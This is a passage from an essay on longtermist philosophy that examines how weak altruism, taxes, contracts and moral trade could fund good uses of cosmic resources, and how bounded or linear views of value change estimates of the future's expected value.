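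People can also prefer a deal within a smaller group to one that includes everyone. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of resources spent on her own projects at 1, on her nation at 0.01 and on the shared good at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each gave one unit to the nation, the total would be worth ten million to her (a billion × 0.01). If all ten billion people each gave one unit to the shared good, the total would be worth only one million to her (ten billion × 0.0001). She would therefore prefer the nationalist deal, even though its project is better only from her nation's point of view.

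Even an agreement among all humans might leave out something important, because people may particularly value the happiness of minds like their own. They might then fill galaxies with happy humans when other kinds of minds could have been happier with the same resources.

### Taxes

Governments solve the free-rider problem by making everyone pay. A voter can't get 755 by exempting herself from the tax, so she chooses between 505 if everyone pays and 260 if nobody does.

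This may help explain why so few Californian shoppers bought cage-free or organic eggs, even though most voters later chose to ban eggs from caged hens. A shopper who pays an extra dollar helps about one hen, while a voter who accepts the same extra dollar helps every hen in the state's supply.

Taxes are a crude tool because people have to pay for things they don't value, and a minority may pay for everyone else's favourite causes without getting its own. A government can't fix this by exempting people who say they don't care about a cause, because anyone who wanted to keep the money would say that. Friedman also worried that the majority might stop taxing itself to help the unfortunate and start taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no remedy except the voters' self-restraint and goodwill.

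Still, Forethought thinks taxation is currently the best approach. It favours spreading power widely under one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It warns against a future of millions of independent states with no way to make each other contribute. An owner who has already settled a galaxy billions of light years away may also be hard to tax, so people might need to set aside galaxies for the shared good before anyone leaves.

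### Why contracts might not work

It would be better if people who wanted a good could agree to pay for it without involving anyone else. Forethought was initially optimistic about this, since advanced AI could make contracts easy to write and impossible to break, but then found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent.

The obvious solution is an *assurance contract*, in which people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, nobody risks paying for a failed project, and nobody can get the good without contributing. But then one person's refusal cancels the contract, even if that person was confused or never really wanted the good.

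If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, it can take effect despite some refusals, but each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought works through an example with 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 and the contract spends $900 on the good. The model treats any payments beyond that as wasted. The $900 of spending is worth $9 to each person, so a signatory gains $8 after paying $1.

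Her signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case she gains $8. If 900 or more others sign, she has paid a dollar for something she would have got anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time.

In a larger population, any one signature is less likely to be decisive, but success is worth more to each person because more people pay. Forethought finds that the second effect is stronger, so a larger population makes the contract more likely to succeed if people value the good just as much relative to their own projects. Even so, the gains usually have to be enormous. Suppose 100 million people each sign with a probability of about 90%. The chance that any one signature is decisive is at most about 1 in 7,500. If success is worth $900 to each person,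 that chance is worth at most about 12 cents, much less than the dollar each signer would pay. Forethought calculates that such a contract would succeed only 0.001% of the time, compared with 99% if success were worth $90,000 to each person.

The other schemes that Forethought considers don't remove the difficulty:

- A *dominant assurance contract* pays signatories a small sum if the deal fails. But people free-ride because they hope it will succeed without them.
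- *Quadratic funding* encourages gifts by matching them. Somebody has to provide the matching money, and without taxes it isn't clear who would.

Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that no voluntary scheme within certain classes can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Their proof covers schemes with a single round of decisions, so a scheme in which people can see who has already contributed might do better. Forethought has spent less time looking for schemes of that kind.

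Advanced technology might also let people free-ride by changing what they want. Someone who expected an offer could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the shared good. The organiser would then see no point in including her, and the others would fund what she used to want. Everyone who cares has the same reason to do this, and if they all did, nobody would be left to fund the good. An organiser could respond by promising to include everyone who had ever cared, but would have to do so before people altered their minds.

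Social pressure doesn't have these problems, and Friedman thought it could be enough in small communities. Forethought doubts that it works well in groups larger than hundreds or thousands of people, and the main model requires far more people than that.

### Cooperation with people nobody can reach

Forethought also proposes a way to fund shared goods without taxes or contracts, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains huge numbers of other civilisations, some of their members probably make decisions in much the same way as a given owner here. She can't affect what they do, but her choice is evidence about theirs. If she spends a dollar on copies of herself, they probably spend theirs on copies of themselves, which she doesn't value. If she spends it on something they all value, they probably do too, and she values all of it. Forethought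 suggests that each dollar she moved to the shared good could correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars of spending elsewhere. She would have no reason to free-ride, since doing so would be evidence that the others were free-riding too. The argument would apply even to a sole ruler of everything humans can reach. However, it works only for owners who treat their choices as evidence and think that enough distant strangers reason as they do. The paper's authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

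### Buying from people who don't care

Funding a moral public good requires people to want the same thing, but *moral trade* can work when they don't. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poorest people and thinks animals don't matter. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul gives up a small convenience in return for several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both are pleased with the trade, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

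Even opponents can make moral trades. If one colleague is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, they can agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Victoria could also pay somebody to become a vegetarian even if that person had no moral reason to. This kind of trade best fits a few devoted altruists among a large number of indifferent owners. The indifferent owners would change how they do things, which matters little to them, in exchange for resources from the altruists. Forethought suggests that a minority who cared about digital minds could greatly improve the welfare of those minds this way, as long as treating them well didn't take many resources.

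Suppose one owner in 1,000 is such an altruist, and each owner has 1,000 galaxies. The other 999 run projects that cause suffering. If harmless methods use 1% more resources, she would need about 9,990 galaxies to compensate all of them. She has only 1,000, so she can prevent about a tenth of the suffering. If harmless methods use 0.1% more, she can prevent all of it with 999 galaxies. In general, altruists can compensate everyone for using harmless methods if their share of all resources is at least about as large as the fraction of extra resources those methods require. Compensating owners helps the victims themselves, unlike creating happy people to offset the suffering.

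Those figures are based on her paying only what the change costs. The sellers may hold out for more because they know how much she cares. If there are several altruists, each would also prefer the others to pay, so even a devoted minority may need a tax or an agreement among its members.

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, so she can check on him or have him put down a deposit. She also has to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, but no contract can settle that, and Paul may not know himself.

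This second problem could undermine weak altruism. An owner who would have switched to harmless methods at her own expense has a reason to wait once she hears that someone is paying people to switch. The altruist may then spend much of her fortune on changes that would have happened anyway.

There are few examples of moral trade to learn from. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped supporters of different candidates in different states swap votes. In 2012, the website Repledge was meant to let Democratic and Republican donors cancel out each other's gifts and send the money to charity, but it shut down before anyone could trade, presumably for legal reasons.

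### When there is a lot to gain

Trade is most useful to people who want different parts of the universe. Forethought imagines a majority who would be happy with a pleasant society in the Milky Way and a minority of total utilitarians, who want to create as much well-being as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority started with very little.

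Owners may also differ in patience or tolerance for risk. A cautious owner might trade several distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy for one nearby galaxy that is certainly empty. For this reason, Forethought expects people whose wants have diminishing returns to trade most of their resources to people with linear preferences.

Such trades could raise the lone altruist's share among 1,000 owners from 0.1% to about 1%, but the remaining 99% would go to the 99 other owners with linear preferences.

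### When both sides want everything

She has much less to gain from trading with those rivals. Suppose she and a monument-builder each own one galaxy, and both have linear preferences. If he gives her a tenth of his galaxy, he loses as much by his own values as she gains by hers. To compensate him, she would have to give him at least a tenth of her own, because he values every equal-sized piece equally.

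They could still look for a hybrid that satisfies both, but even a perfect one would only double what each owner had before. Inhabited monument parks that were nine-tenths as good for each owner as their ideal use would give each 1.8 times as much. To gain a hundredfold, 100 owners would have to find a single use of their galaxies that was almost ideal for all of them, and Forethought doubts that one would usually exist.

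People with similar values can find it even harder to compromise. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably compromise more easily with Claudia than with Bob, because a place of worship can be environmentally friendly but can't be devoted to two rival gods.

Moral public goods don't have the same limit, because the gain grows with the number of people who take part. If the altruist's 99 rivals each valued happy strangers a fiftieth as much as their own projects, they would do almost twice as well by their own values if they all switched to helping strangers. If they valued strangers only a two-hundredth as much, 99 rivals would be too few to make the switch worthwhile, but a million would be enough.

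Majority rule can prevent moral trade. Forethought warns that a majority might ban something it doesn't much value, even if a minority values it highly and would have paid for it. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group rather than to get good results. A government that collects taxes for the shared good could therefore also stop altruists from using their own galaxies as they think best.

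Concentrated power could prevent trade. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a devoted altruist. A ruler drawn at random would have a 0.1% chance of being one, while a million equally rich owners would include about 1,000 altruists, who would hold about 0.1% of the resources. The altruists' expected share is the same in both cases, but the thousand altruists could increase theirs by trading with the other owners. If the ruler were one of the indifferent 99.9%, nobody could trade with him for better treatment of digital minds, because he would already own everything they could offer.

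## How much good a small share buys

Suppose altruism, whether through weak preferences or trade, ends up directing 0.001% of ten billion galaxies, about half the number Ord thinks we could reach. That share is 100,000 galaxies, which contain 5 × 10¹⁵ stars at the low end of Ord's figures. If one star in a million had 100 billion happy people living around it, there would be 5 × 10²⁰ happy people, or more than 60 billion for each person alive today.

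So the future would contain an enormous amount of good. But it might still fall far short of the best it could have been, because the other 9,999,900,000 galaxies would go to monuments and other things that don't benefit strangers. Whether it does depends on how value grows with resources.

On an *unbounded* moral view, total value has no ceiling. The simplest kind is linear, so each extra galaxy of happy people adds as much value as the first. On a *bounded* view, total value approaches a ceiling as more good things are added. For example, if the value of g happy galaxies is g/(g + 1), one galaxy gets halfway to the ceiling and no number of galaxies gets past it. The table gives the value of different futures as a share of what all ten billion galaxies could have achieved:

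| Happy galaxies | Linear view | Halfway to the ceiling at one galaxy | Halfway at a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 50% | 0.00000011% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 0.011% |
| 1 billion | 10% | almost 100% | 55% |
| 10 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100,000 galaxies yield nearly all the good that is possible if the ceiling on it is low, but almost none of it if the ceiling is very high or there isn't one.

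It may seem strange to give 5 × 10²⁰ happy people a score of 0.001%. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by gambles. Extinction scores 0, and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. On the linear view, then, one chance in 50,000 of filling all ten billion galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is twice as good as the certainty of filling 100,000. Many people find that absurd, which is one reason to think that value has a ceiling. (Someone who accepts the comparison could still think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives.)

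### Which views are easy to satisfy

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or nearby, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. A moral view is *easygoing* if, on that view, many likely futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one, and *fussy* if hardly any are.

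On linear views, the value of a future is proportional to its scale, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible across the reachable galaxies.

Many bounded views are also fussy. Suppose the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and aliens far beyond our reach have already filled a trillion galaxies with happy lives. The universe is so close to its ceiling that nothing we do can add much. With the formula g/(g + 1), filling 100,000 more galaxies would add 0.00101% of what filling ten billion would add. A linear view gives almost the same answer, 0.001%, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

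An easygoing view therefore needs a low ceiling on the difference that *humanity* makes, whatever happens elsewhere. This has an odd consequence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether aliens fill ten galaxies with happy people or none, and humanity has two plans:

- Under the steady plan, humanity fills five galaxies either way, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15.
- Under the variable plan, humanity fills 16 if the aliens fill none, and none if they fill ten, so the universe ends up with 16 or 10.

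The variable plan has a better worst case and a better best case than the steady plan. But if only humanity's contribution counts, the steady plan scores 0.83 and the variable plan averages 0.47. Someone with this view would choose the plan that is worse for the universe because it gives humanity a more reliable role.

### Adding a little cruelty

With a low ceiling, we also have to decide how to combine good and bad. One method is to subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to what remains. Another is to apply the ceiling to the good and the bad separately and then subtract.

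A future with ten happy galaxies and one cruel one can score higher or lower than a future with five happy galaxies and no cruelty, depending on whether we count happiness and cruelty together or separately. If we count them together, the first future has nine galaxies' worth of net good and scores 0.90, while the second scores 0.83, so the extra happiness makes up for the cruelty. If we count them separately, the first scores 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and the second still scores 0.83, so the extra happiness no longer makes up for the cruelty.

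Now add 1,000 cruel galaxies to the future with 100,000 happy ones. Suppose that, unless the table says otherwise, a cruel galaxy is as bad as a happy one is good, and that the ceiling is the low one:

| Moral view | 100,000 happy galaxies | With 1,000 cruel ones as well |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weight | 0.001% | 0.00099% |
| Linear, bad weighs 10 times as much | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| Linear, bad weighs 1,000 times as much | 0.001% | −0.009% |
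| Ceiling, counted together | 99.999% | 99.999% |
| Ceiling and matching floor, counted separately | 99.999% | 0.1% |
| Ceiling but no floor, counted separately | 99.999% | −99,900% |

The last row is not a misprint. Happiness can never contribute more than 1 to the score, while each cruel galaxy subtracts another 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider separate counting the more natural method, and they show that under it, a tiny share of cruelty can greatly limit a future's value. Suppose one utopian star system gets value at least halfway to the ceiling, and one star system as cruel as the first is good gets it at least halfway to the floor. A civilisation that used 10²² star systems and made one of them cruel could then achieve no more than half of what was possible. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, the same proportion would be four-millionths of a cent.

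Counting good and bad together makes a view easygoing, but it has a peculiar result of its own. On such a view, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out is worth no more than extinction. Adding one utopian solar system can make that future more than half as good as the best feasible one. Few people would think that one pleasant solar system could make so much difference to a universe with so much misery in it.

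A floor doesn't make separate counting much more attractive. Once 1,000 galaxies are cruel, raising that number to a billion lowers the score by only about 0.001. Adding a hundredth of a galaxy of happy people to a universe without any happiness would more than make up for that drop.

Yet a view that limits how good the future can be, but not how bad, may imply that extinction is better than risking a bad future. If extinction scores 0, the best future 1 and a bad one −999, then extinction is better whenever the chance of the bad future is above one in 1,000.

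For the cheap altruism argument, these views differ most in what altruists should do with their galaxies. On the linear view with equal weights, turning a cruel galaxy into a happy one does only twice as much good as filling an empty one. On a view with a low ceiling and separate counting, the first few happy galaxies achieve nearly all the good that happiness can add, and altruists do far more good by giving the other 99,990 or so to cruel owners in exchange for ending their cruelty.

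### Suffering first, and no need for new people

In the linear example, the future becomes worse than extinction once a unit of suffering weighs more than 100 times as much as a unit of happiness. This threshold depends on the ratio of happy galaxies to cruel ones, not on how many there are. Multiplying both by a million would multiply the future's value by a million, whether that value is positive or negative. In draft work that allows for uncertainty about morality, MacAskill estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With those weights, this future is still much better than extinction.

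On the strictest suffering-focused views, happiness can't outweigh any suffering, so the value of this future depends only on the 1,000 cruel galaxies and not on the 100,000 happy ones. Somebody with such a view would still value altruism, but only where it prevented suffering. She might prefer owners to leave most of space empty.

Other people see no value in creating new happy people but want those who exist to do well. Almost any altruistic share would be enough for that, since giving each of the eight billion people now alive their own star would take less than a fifth of an average galaxy.

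But people who think this way usually still believe it is bad to create someone who will suffer. For them, the 1,000 galaxies of victims count in full, while the happy galaxies add value only by benefiting people who would have existed anyway. Their view then works much like one that limits how good the future can be but not how bad. Even a small amount of cruelty would make the future bad, however many happy people altruists created.

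### Not knowing which view is right

A future with 100,000 happy galaxies scores 0.001% on the linear view and 99.999% on the low-ceiling view. Someone who thought the two views equally likely might average the scores and get 50%. That treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on both views.

MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this would make the weight of a moral view depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices between futures of a fixed size. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider that absurd, and the methods they find more plausible put more at stake on unbounded views than on bounded ones. They don't claim to have settled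 the matter, but if they are right, 50% is too high a score for a future that wastes nearly all its galaxies.

Views with low ceilings take few resources to satisfy. If the altruists held a thousand such views, they could devote ten galaxies to each and bring it 91% of the way to its ceiling, as long as its supporters didn't mind what happened elsewhere. That would leave 90,000 of the altruists' 100,000 galaxies for people with linear views.

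### Whether weak altruism aims well

So far, we have assumed that each happy galaxy is as good as a galaxy can be. The *best-use value* of a unit of resources is the most value it could produce, on a given moral view. If altruists achieve only 1% of the best-use value of their 100,000 galaxies, they do as much good as 1,000 perfectly used ones. On the linear view, that cuts the future's score from one hundred-thousandth to one ten-millionth. With the low ceiling, the score is still 99.9%, because there are enough galaxies to make up for how poorly each is used.

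MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others. Part of their evidence is that people's best experiences seem far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is suggestive at best, since intensity isn't the same as value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect Russell was exaggerating. But all these people had similar brains, and other kinds of minds might be capable of much better experiences.

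The other part is a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on any one of them makes the whole value low. If there are five factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1, the average score on each is 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034.

Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one of them right might well get the others right too. If all five always had the same score, the product would average 0.17, more than five times the average if they were independent.

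*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a future can fall between superb and nearly worthless, even if the best uses of resources are much better than the rest, because owners can divide their resources among different uses. On a linear view, a future with a third of its galaxies in their best use and the rest wasted is a third as good as the best. The paper also rejects the attempt to rule out such middling futures by appealing to a ceiling on value.

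Weak altruists could miss the best uses of their resources in several ways, such as by helping only their own kind. Christiano doubts that this would lose much, arguing in *Why might the future be good?* that wanting people with some morally irrelevant trait to flourish isn't very different from wanting people to flourish. That seems right for a trait like nationality, which hardly affects how much good a galaxy can do, but being human may affect it a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the vast collective benefits that mass-produced digital minds could get from resources. If a galaxy of humans did a thousandth as much good as a galaxy of digital minds, an altruist who helped only humans would do as much good with 100,000 galaxies as they could have done with 100 galaxies of digital minds.

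They might create nature reserves. Some environmentalists would be delighted with 100,000 untouched galaxies, but someone who wants those galaxies full of happy people would see them as a total waste.

Future altruists might also have mistaken ideas of a good life. Philosophers disagree about whether people's wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, of getting what they want, or partly of things like knowledge and friendship. Donors today rarely have to choose between these views, because curing somebody's malaria is good on all three. But an owner who can design minds has to choose, because she could fill her galaxy with blissful beings that know nothing and love nobody, which might be ideal on the first view and nearly worthless on the third. So the good that charity does today is weak evidence that future altruists would aim at the right things.

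Some mistakes could even do harm. On *critical-level* views, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If that level is 10, creating a trillion pleasant but brief lives at level 5 makes the world worse by five trillion units, although summing their wellbeing gives a gain of the same size.

An owner could reduce these risks by finding out what is good before she acts. If she set aside one of her 100,000 galaxies for research, then on the linear view the research would make up for that galaxy if it improved her use of the others by about 0.001%. But she would have to want to do *whatever is best*, and many kind people want something more specific, such as to feed the hungry or protect forests. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to buying a birthday present for your partner. You might still buy the present even if you suspected that centuries of reflection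 would convince you to spend the money on strangers.

Research might not produce agreement, either. Two people could both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kind of mind should have them. If there is no objective answer, what either person considers the ideal use of their galaxies could waste nearly all of them by the other's standards.

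### Christiano's 1%

Christiano claims that altruists would produce most of the future's value even with 1% of the resources. He means their share of the value that actually exists, which is different from both the total amount of good and the share of possible value that is achieved.

He first argues that altruists should, by their own standards, do at least as much good per unit of resources as any other group, because otherwise they could copy what that group does. But to produce most of the value with 1% of the resources, they have to do more than 99 times as much good per unit as everyone else.

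Christiano expects a large gap because self-interest gives people little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds can enjoy life. Future minds might crave survival but feel no joy, and they would then have no selfish reason to change themselves. A law of nature guaranteeing that productive people are happy would prevent this, but he finds such a law implausible.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give some support to this. The best experiences might be possible only for minds so unlike ours that nobody could have those experiences and remain the same person, in which case self-interest wouldn't lead anyone to create them. Selfish owners would still produce some good things, such as knowledge, as a means to other ends. But people who valued those things for their own sake would probably produce more of them, just as someone who loves owning books ends up with more books than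 someone who only wants to be well read.

Still, a factor of 99 is hard to reach. If 2% of selfish spending went to blissful copies as good as anything an altruist would create, selfish people would produce about twice as much value as altruists who used their 1% perfectly.

Even if altruists with 1% of the resources produce most of the value, the future achieves less than 2% of what was possible. On Christiano's roughly linear values, the altruists produce about 1% of the possible value, and everyone else must produce less than they do. Christiano is optimistic about the future as a whole because he separately predicts that altruists will come to control much more than 1% of the resources.

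The claim is even harder to satisfy if altruists spend their resources poorly. If altruists with 1% of the resources achieve only a tenth of best-use value, other people's spending has to be less than 1/990 as good as the best use. If altruists have 0.001% of the resources, it has to be less than about 1/100,000 as good, even if the altruists put everything they have to its best use.

Christiano gives reasons to expect people to direct their altruism reasonably well. He suggests that when people think about the distant future, they tend to make judgments that others would praise, and that most of them want to act on the values they would hold after reflection. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. He is also describing what people want for the long term when their short-term interests are set aside, but a weak altruist still has those interests.

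One objection is that fanatics, like altruists, can fail to achieve their aims. *Should we expect the future to be good?* replies that the future can go badly in more ways than it can go well, so failed altruists are more likely to do harm by accident than failed fanatics are to do good. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. If they are right, a careless altruist with 100,000 galaxies would be more likely to waste them than to do harm.

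## The expected value of the future

To judge the future as a whole, we have to set the good that altruists do against whatever happens in all the other galaxies. A rough sum needs four numbers:

- *a* is the share of all resources that goes to altruism. Assume for now that altruists put it to its best use.
- *s* is the share that owners spend on deliberately hurting others.
- *w* is how much harm a unit spent that way does, compared with the good a unit does in its best use.
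- *b* is the average value of a unit spent on anything else, from monuments to defence. It is negative if the by-products are bad on balance.

As a share of what all resources could achieve, the total value is then

V = a − ws + (1 − a − s)b.

V would be 100% if every galaxy were put to its best use and 0 if the universe were empty. The formula treats value as linear, so someone who thinks value has an upper limit would still have to apply that limit.

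The weight w combines a fact with a moral judgement. It would be higher if a machine built for misery could produce more misery than a machine built for happiness could produce happiness, or if a moral view counted misery more heavily than the same amount of happiness.

### One future at a time

Suppose a is 1%, s is 0.01%, w is 1 and b is −0.1%. Then

V = 1% − 0.01% − (98.99% × 0.1%) ≈ +0.89%.

This future is as good as one in which about 180 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are put to their best use and the rest are empty.

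Now let b be −2%:

V = 1% − 0.01% − (98.99% × 2%) ≈ −0.99%.

The altruists do exactly as much good as before, and hardly anyone is cruel, but an empty universe would be better.

The sign changes when b is about −1%. Nearly all resources go to "everything else", so when a and s are small and w is 1, the future is good on balance only if the altruistic share is larger than the average harm from other projects. If altruists have 1% of the resources, they can offset other projects that do 1% as much harm per galaxy as altruism does good, but if they have only a millionth of the resources, that limit falls to a millionth.

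In the example about offsets, the suffering in the historical games was a thousandth of the happiness that purpose-built computers could produce. If every galaxy outside the altruists' 1% were full of such games, b would be −0.1% and the future would still be good. If the games produced ten times as much suffering, the total would be almost zero.

Raising w makes even rare cruelty important:

| Weight of deliberate harm | b = 0 | b = −0.1% | b = −2% |
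|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | +0.99% | +0.89% | −0.99% |
| w = 10 | +0.90% | +0.80% | −1.08% |
| w = 100 | 0 | −0.10% | −1.98% |

When w is 100, the 0.01% spent on harm cancels all the good done by the 1% spent on altruism. The total then has the same sign as b, however small b is.

If deliberate harm gets extra weight because suffering matters more than happiness, unintended suffering should get it too. This can change b a lot, because b is a net figure. Suppose b is −0.1% because other projects produce 0.4% in happiness and 0.5% in suffering. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, b falls to −1.6% and the total to −0.62%. If it counts ten times as much, b is −4.6% and the total is −3.65%. The total turns negative at a weight of about 2.8, below the 4 to 10 that MacAskill suggests.

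The altruists may also fall short of the best use. If they achieve only a tenth of its value, their 1% contributes 0.1%. The total then drops to just below zero, even with b at −0.1% and no extra weight on suffering.

### Averaging over several futures

Nobody knows who the owners will be, so the expected value has to cover several possibilities. The probabilities here are invented:

| Scenario | Probability | a | s | b | V if w = 1 | V if w = 10 |
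|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous owners | 10% | 30% | 0 | 0 | +30% | +30% |
| Owners who care a little | 60% | 1% | 0.01% | −0.1% | +0.89% | +0.80% |
| Indifferent owners | 29% | 0 | 0 | −2% | −2% | −2% |
| A cruel owner | 1% | 0 | 50% | 0 | −50% | −500% |
| **Expected value** | | | | | **+2.5%** | **−2.1%** |

If w is 1, the generous owners contribute three percentage points to the expected value, and everyone else together subtracts about half a point. Weak altruism, in the second row, is by far the most likely outcome, but it adds only half a point. If the generous owners' 10% went to the owners who care a little, the expected value would be about −0.5%.

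If w is 10, the future still has a 70% chance of being good, and the most likely future is slightly good. But the expected value is −2.1%, because there is a 1% chance of a cruel owner. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would raise the expected value to +2.4%. The owners who care a little would have to become more than eight times as generous to raise it by the same amount.

The expected value crosses zero when the chance of a cruel owner is about 0.6%, but nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.6% chance from a 0.1% chance of something that has never happened.

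### What people have estimated

Forethought reports that in *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, at under 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% in response to arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. On a linear view, this percentage means roughly the same as V.

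An estimate of 10% could mean a 10% chance of a perfect future and a 90% chance of one with no value, or a certainty that altruists will use a tenth of the resources perfectly.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give no percentage but conclude that space colonisation by humans or their successors has positive expected value on most moral views concerned with welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

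Jacy (2022) is more pessimistic in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*. Jacy lists arguments on both sides, scores them and combines the scores in several ways. The result is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the calculation gives each answer, not the probabilities of good and bad futures. Jacy warns that the same piece of history can support several of the arguments, which makes it easy to count twice.

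Tomasik's 70% chance that colonising space would increase total suffering doesn't measure how large the increase would be, and Tomasik accepts that happiness would probably increase too. Even with that 70% chance, colonisation could reduce expected suffering. If it had a 70% chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30% chance of removing three, it would remove 0.2 units on average.

So these judgements can't go on a single scale, but it is possible to see which terms of the sum their authors disagree about.

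### How much will aim at the good

MacAskill's estimate depends mostly on a and on how close altruists come to the best use of their resources. Forethought argues that the expected value need not be close to zero even if only a tiny fraction of possible futures are nearly as good as they could be. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but the world has many aircraft because people try to build them.

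Forethought doubts that most future people will try to do what is best, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may find them alien or might even avoid learning them, and those who do learn them may not want to act on them. If there are not, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same values.

Moral agreement today is weak evidence that people would still agree after much more reflection, because they have done little of it so far. Forethought compares them to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres each, they must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

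Past moral progress doesn't guarantee more either. Liberal values may have spread partly because they helped industrial societies grow richer, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. People also tend to call a change progress when it leads to their own values. Someone who thinks creating happy people is good, for example, could see the fall in family size as a great loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people.

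Forethought therefore puts more hope in a minority who aim at the right thing and trade with everyone else. Trade would raise a, though threats would raise s. MacAskill's estimate is well below 50% partly because trade achieves little between people with linear values.

One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz gives another reason to lower the contribution from a. A bad future needs only pain, but many people think a good one needs a complicated mixture of things, such as freedom, knowledge, friendship and pleasure. If they are right, an altruist might need many times more resources to create a given amount of good than a cruel owner would need to create as much harm. Someone who values only happiness has less reason to worry about this, since happiness may be as simple as pain.

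### Deliberate help against deliberate harm

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a to be much larger than s. They compare what future owners will want for others with what we would want after long reflection. The two could be *parallel* (they agree), *anti-parallel* (owners value exactly what we disvalue), or *orthogonal* (owners care about things that don't matter to us).

Few owners are likely to want the exact opposite of what we want, because there are so many possible things to want. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has no reason to object to happy people in themselves. It might still hurt them, but that harm should be counted in b.

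Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the good futures would contain more value than the bad ones would contain harm, though they don't claim that most futures will be good. In a good future, owners use many resources to produce as much good as possible, while in a typical bad one they use most resources for things we don't care about and few to produce as much suffering as possible. The table of scenarios has a similar asymmetry when w is 1, since the generous owners contribute about five times as much good as the indifferent owners do harm.

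They also estimate whether colonisation could be worthwhile for somebody who counts only suffering. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Owners spend 40 times as many resources on deliberate help as on deliberate harm. Harm then gets about 2.5 of every 100 units spent on either.
2. There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things whose condition we would come to care about.
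3. If it does, owners use a quarter of their altruistic resources to relieve the suffering they find.
4. Expected relief is therefore 20% × 25% × 97.5, or about 4.9 units.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that a unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create, so they estimate that colonisation prevents about twice as much suffering as cruelty causes. They call the inputs wild guesses, and they treat the answer as an upper limit because the owners of the resources might run out of suffering to relieve.

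The critic accepts every step except the ratio of 40 to 1, and thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume. People who mean to help often want to create more life, which can also create more suffering. At 10 to 1, harm gets about 10 units and relief about 4.5, so the conclusion reverses. Harm and relief are equal at about 21 to 1, and no evidence about future owners is good enough to show whether their ratio will be higher or lower than that.

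Even at 40 to 1, the calculation includes only suffering that owners create on purpose. If other projects also create suffering, owners have to relieve that much more before colonisation does more good than harm. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, a view the critic defends, can't use any ordinary value of w.

### What everything else does to others

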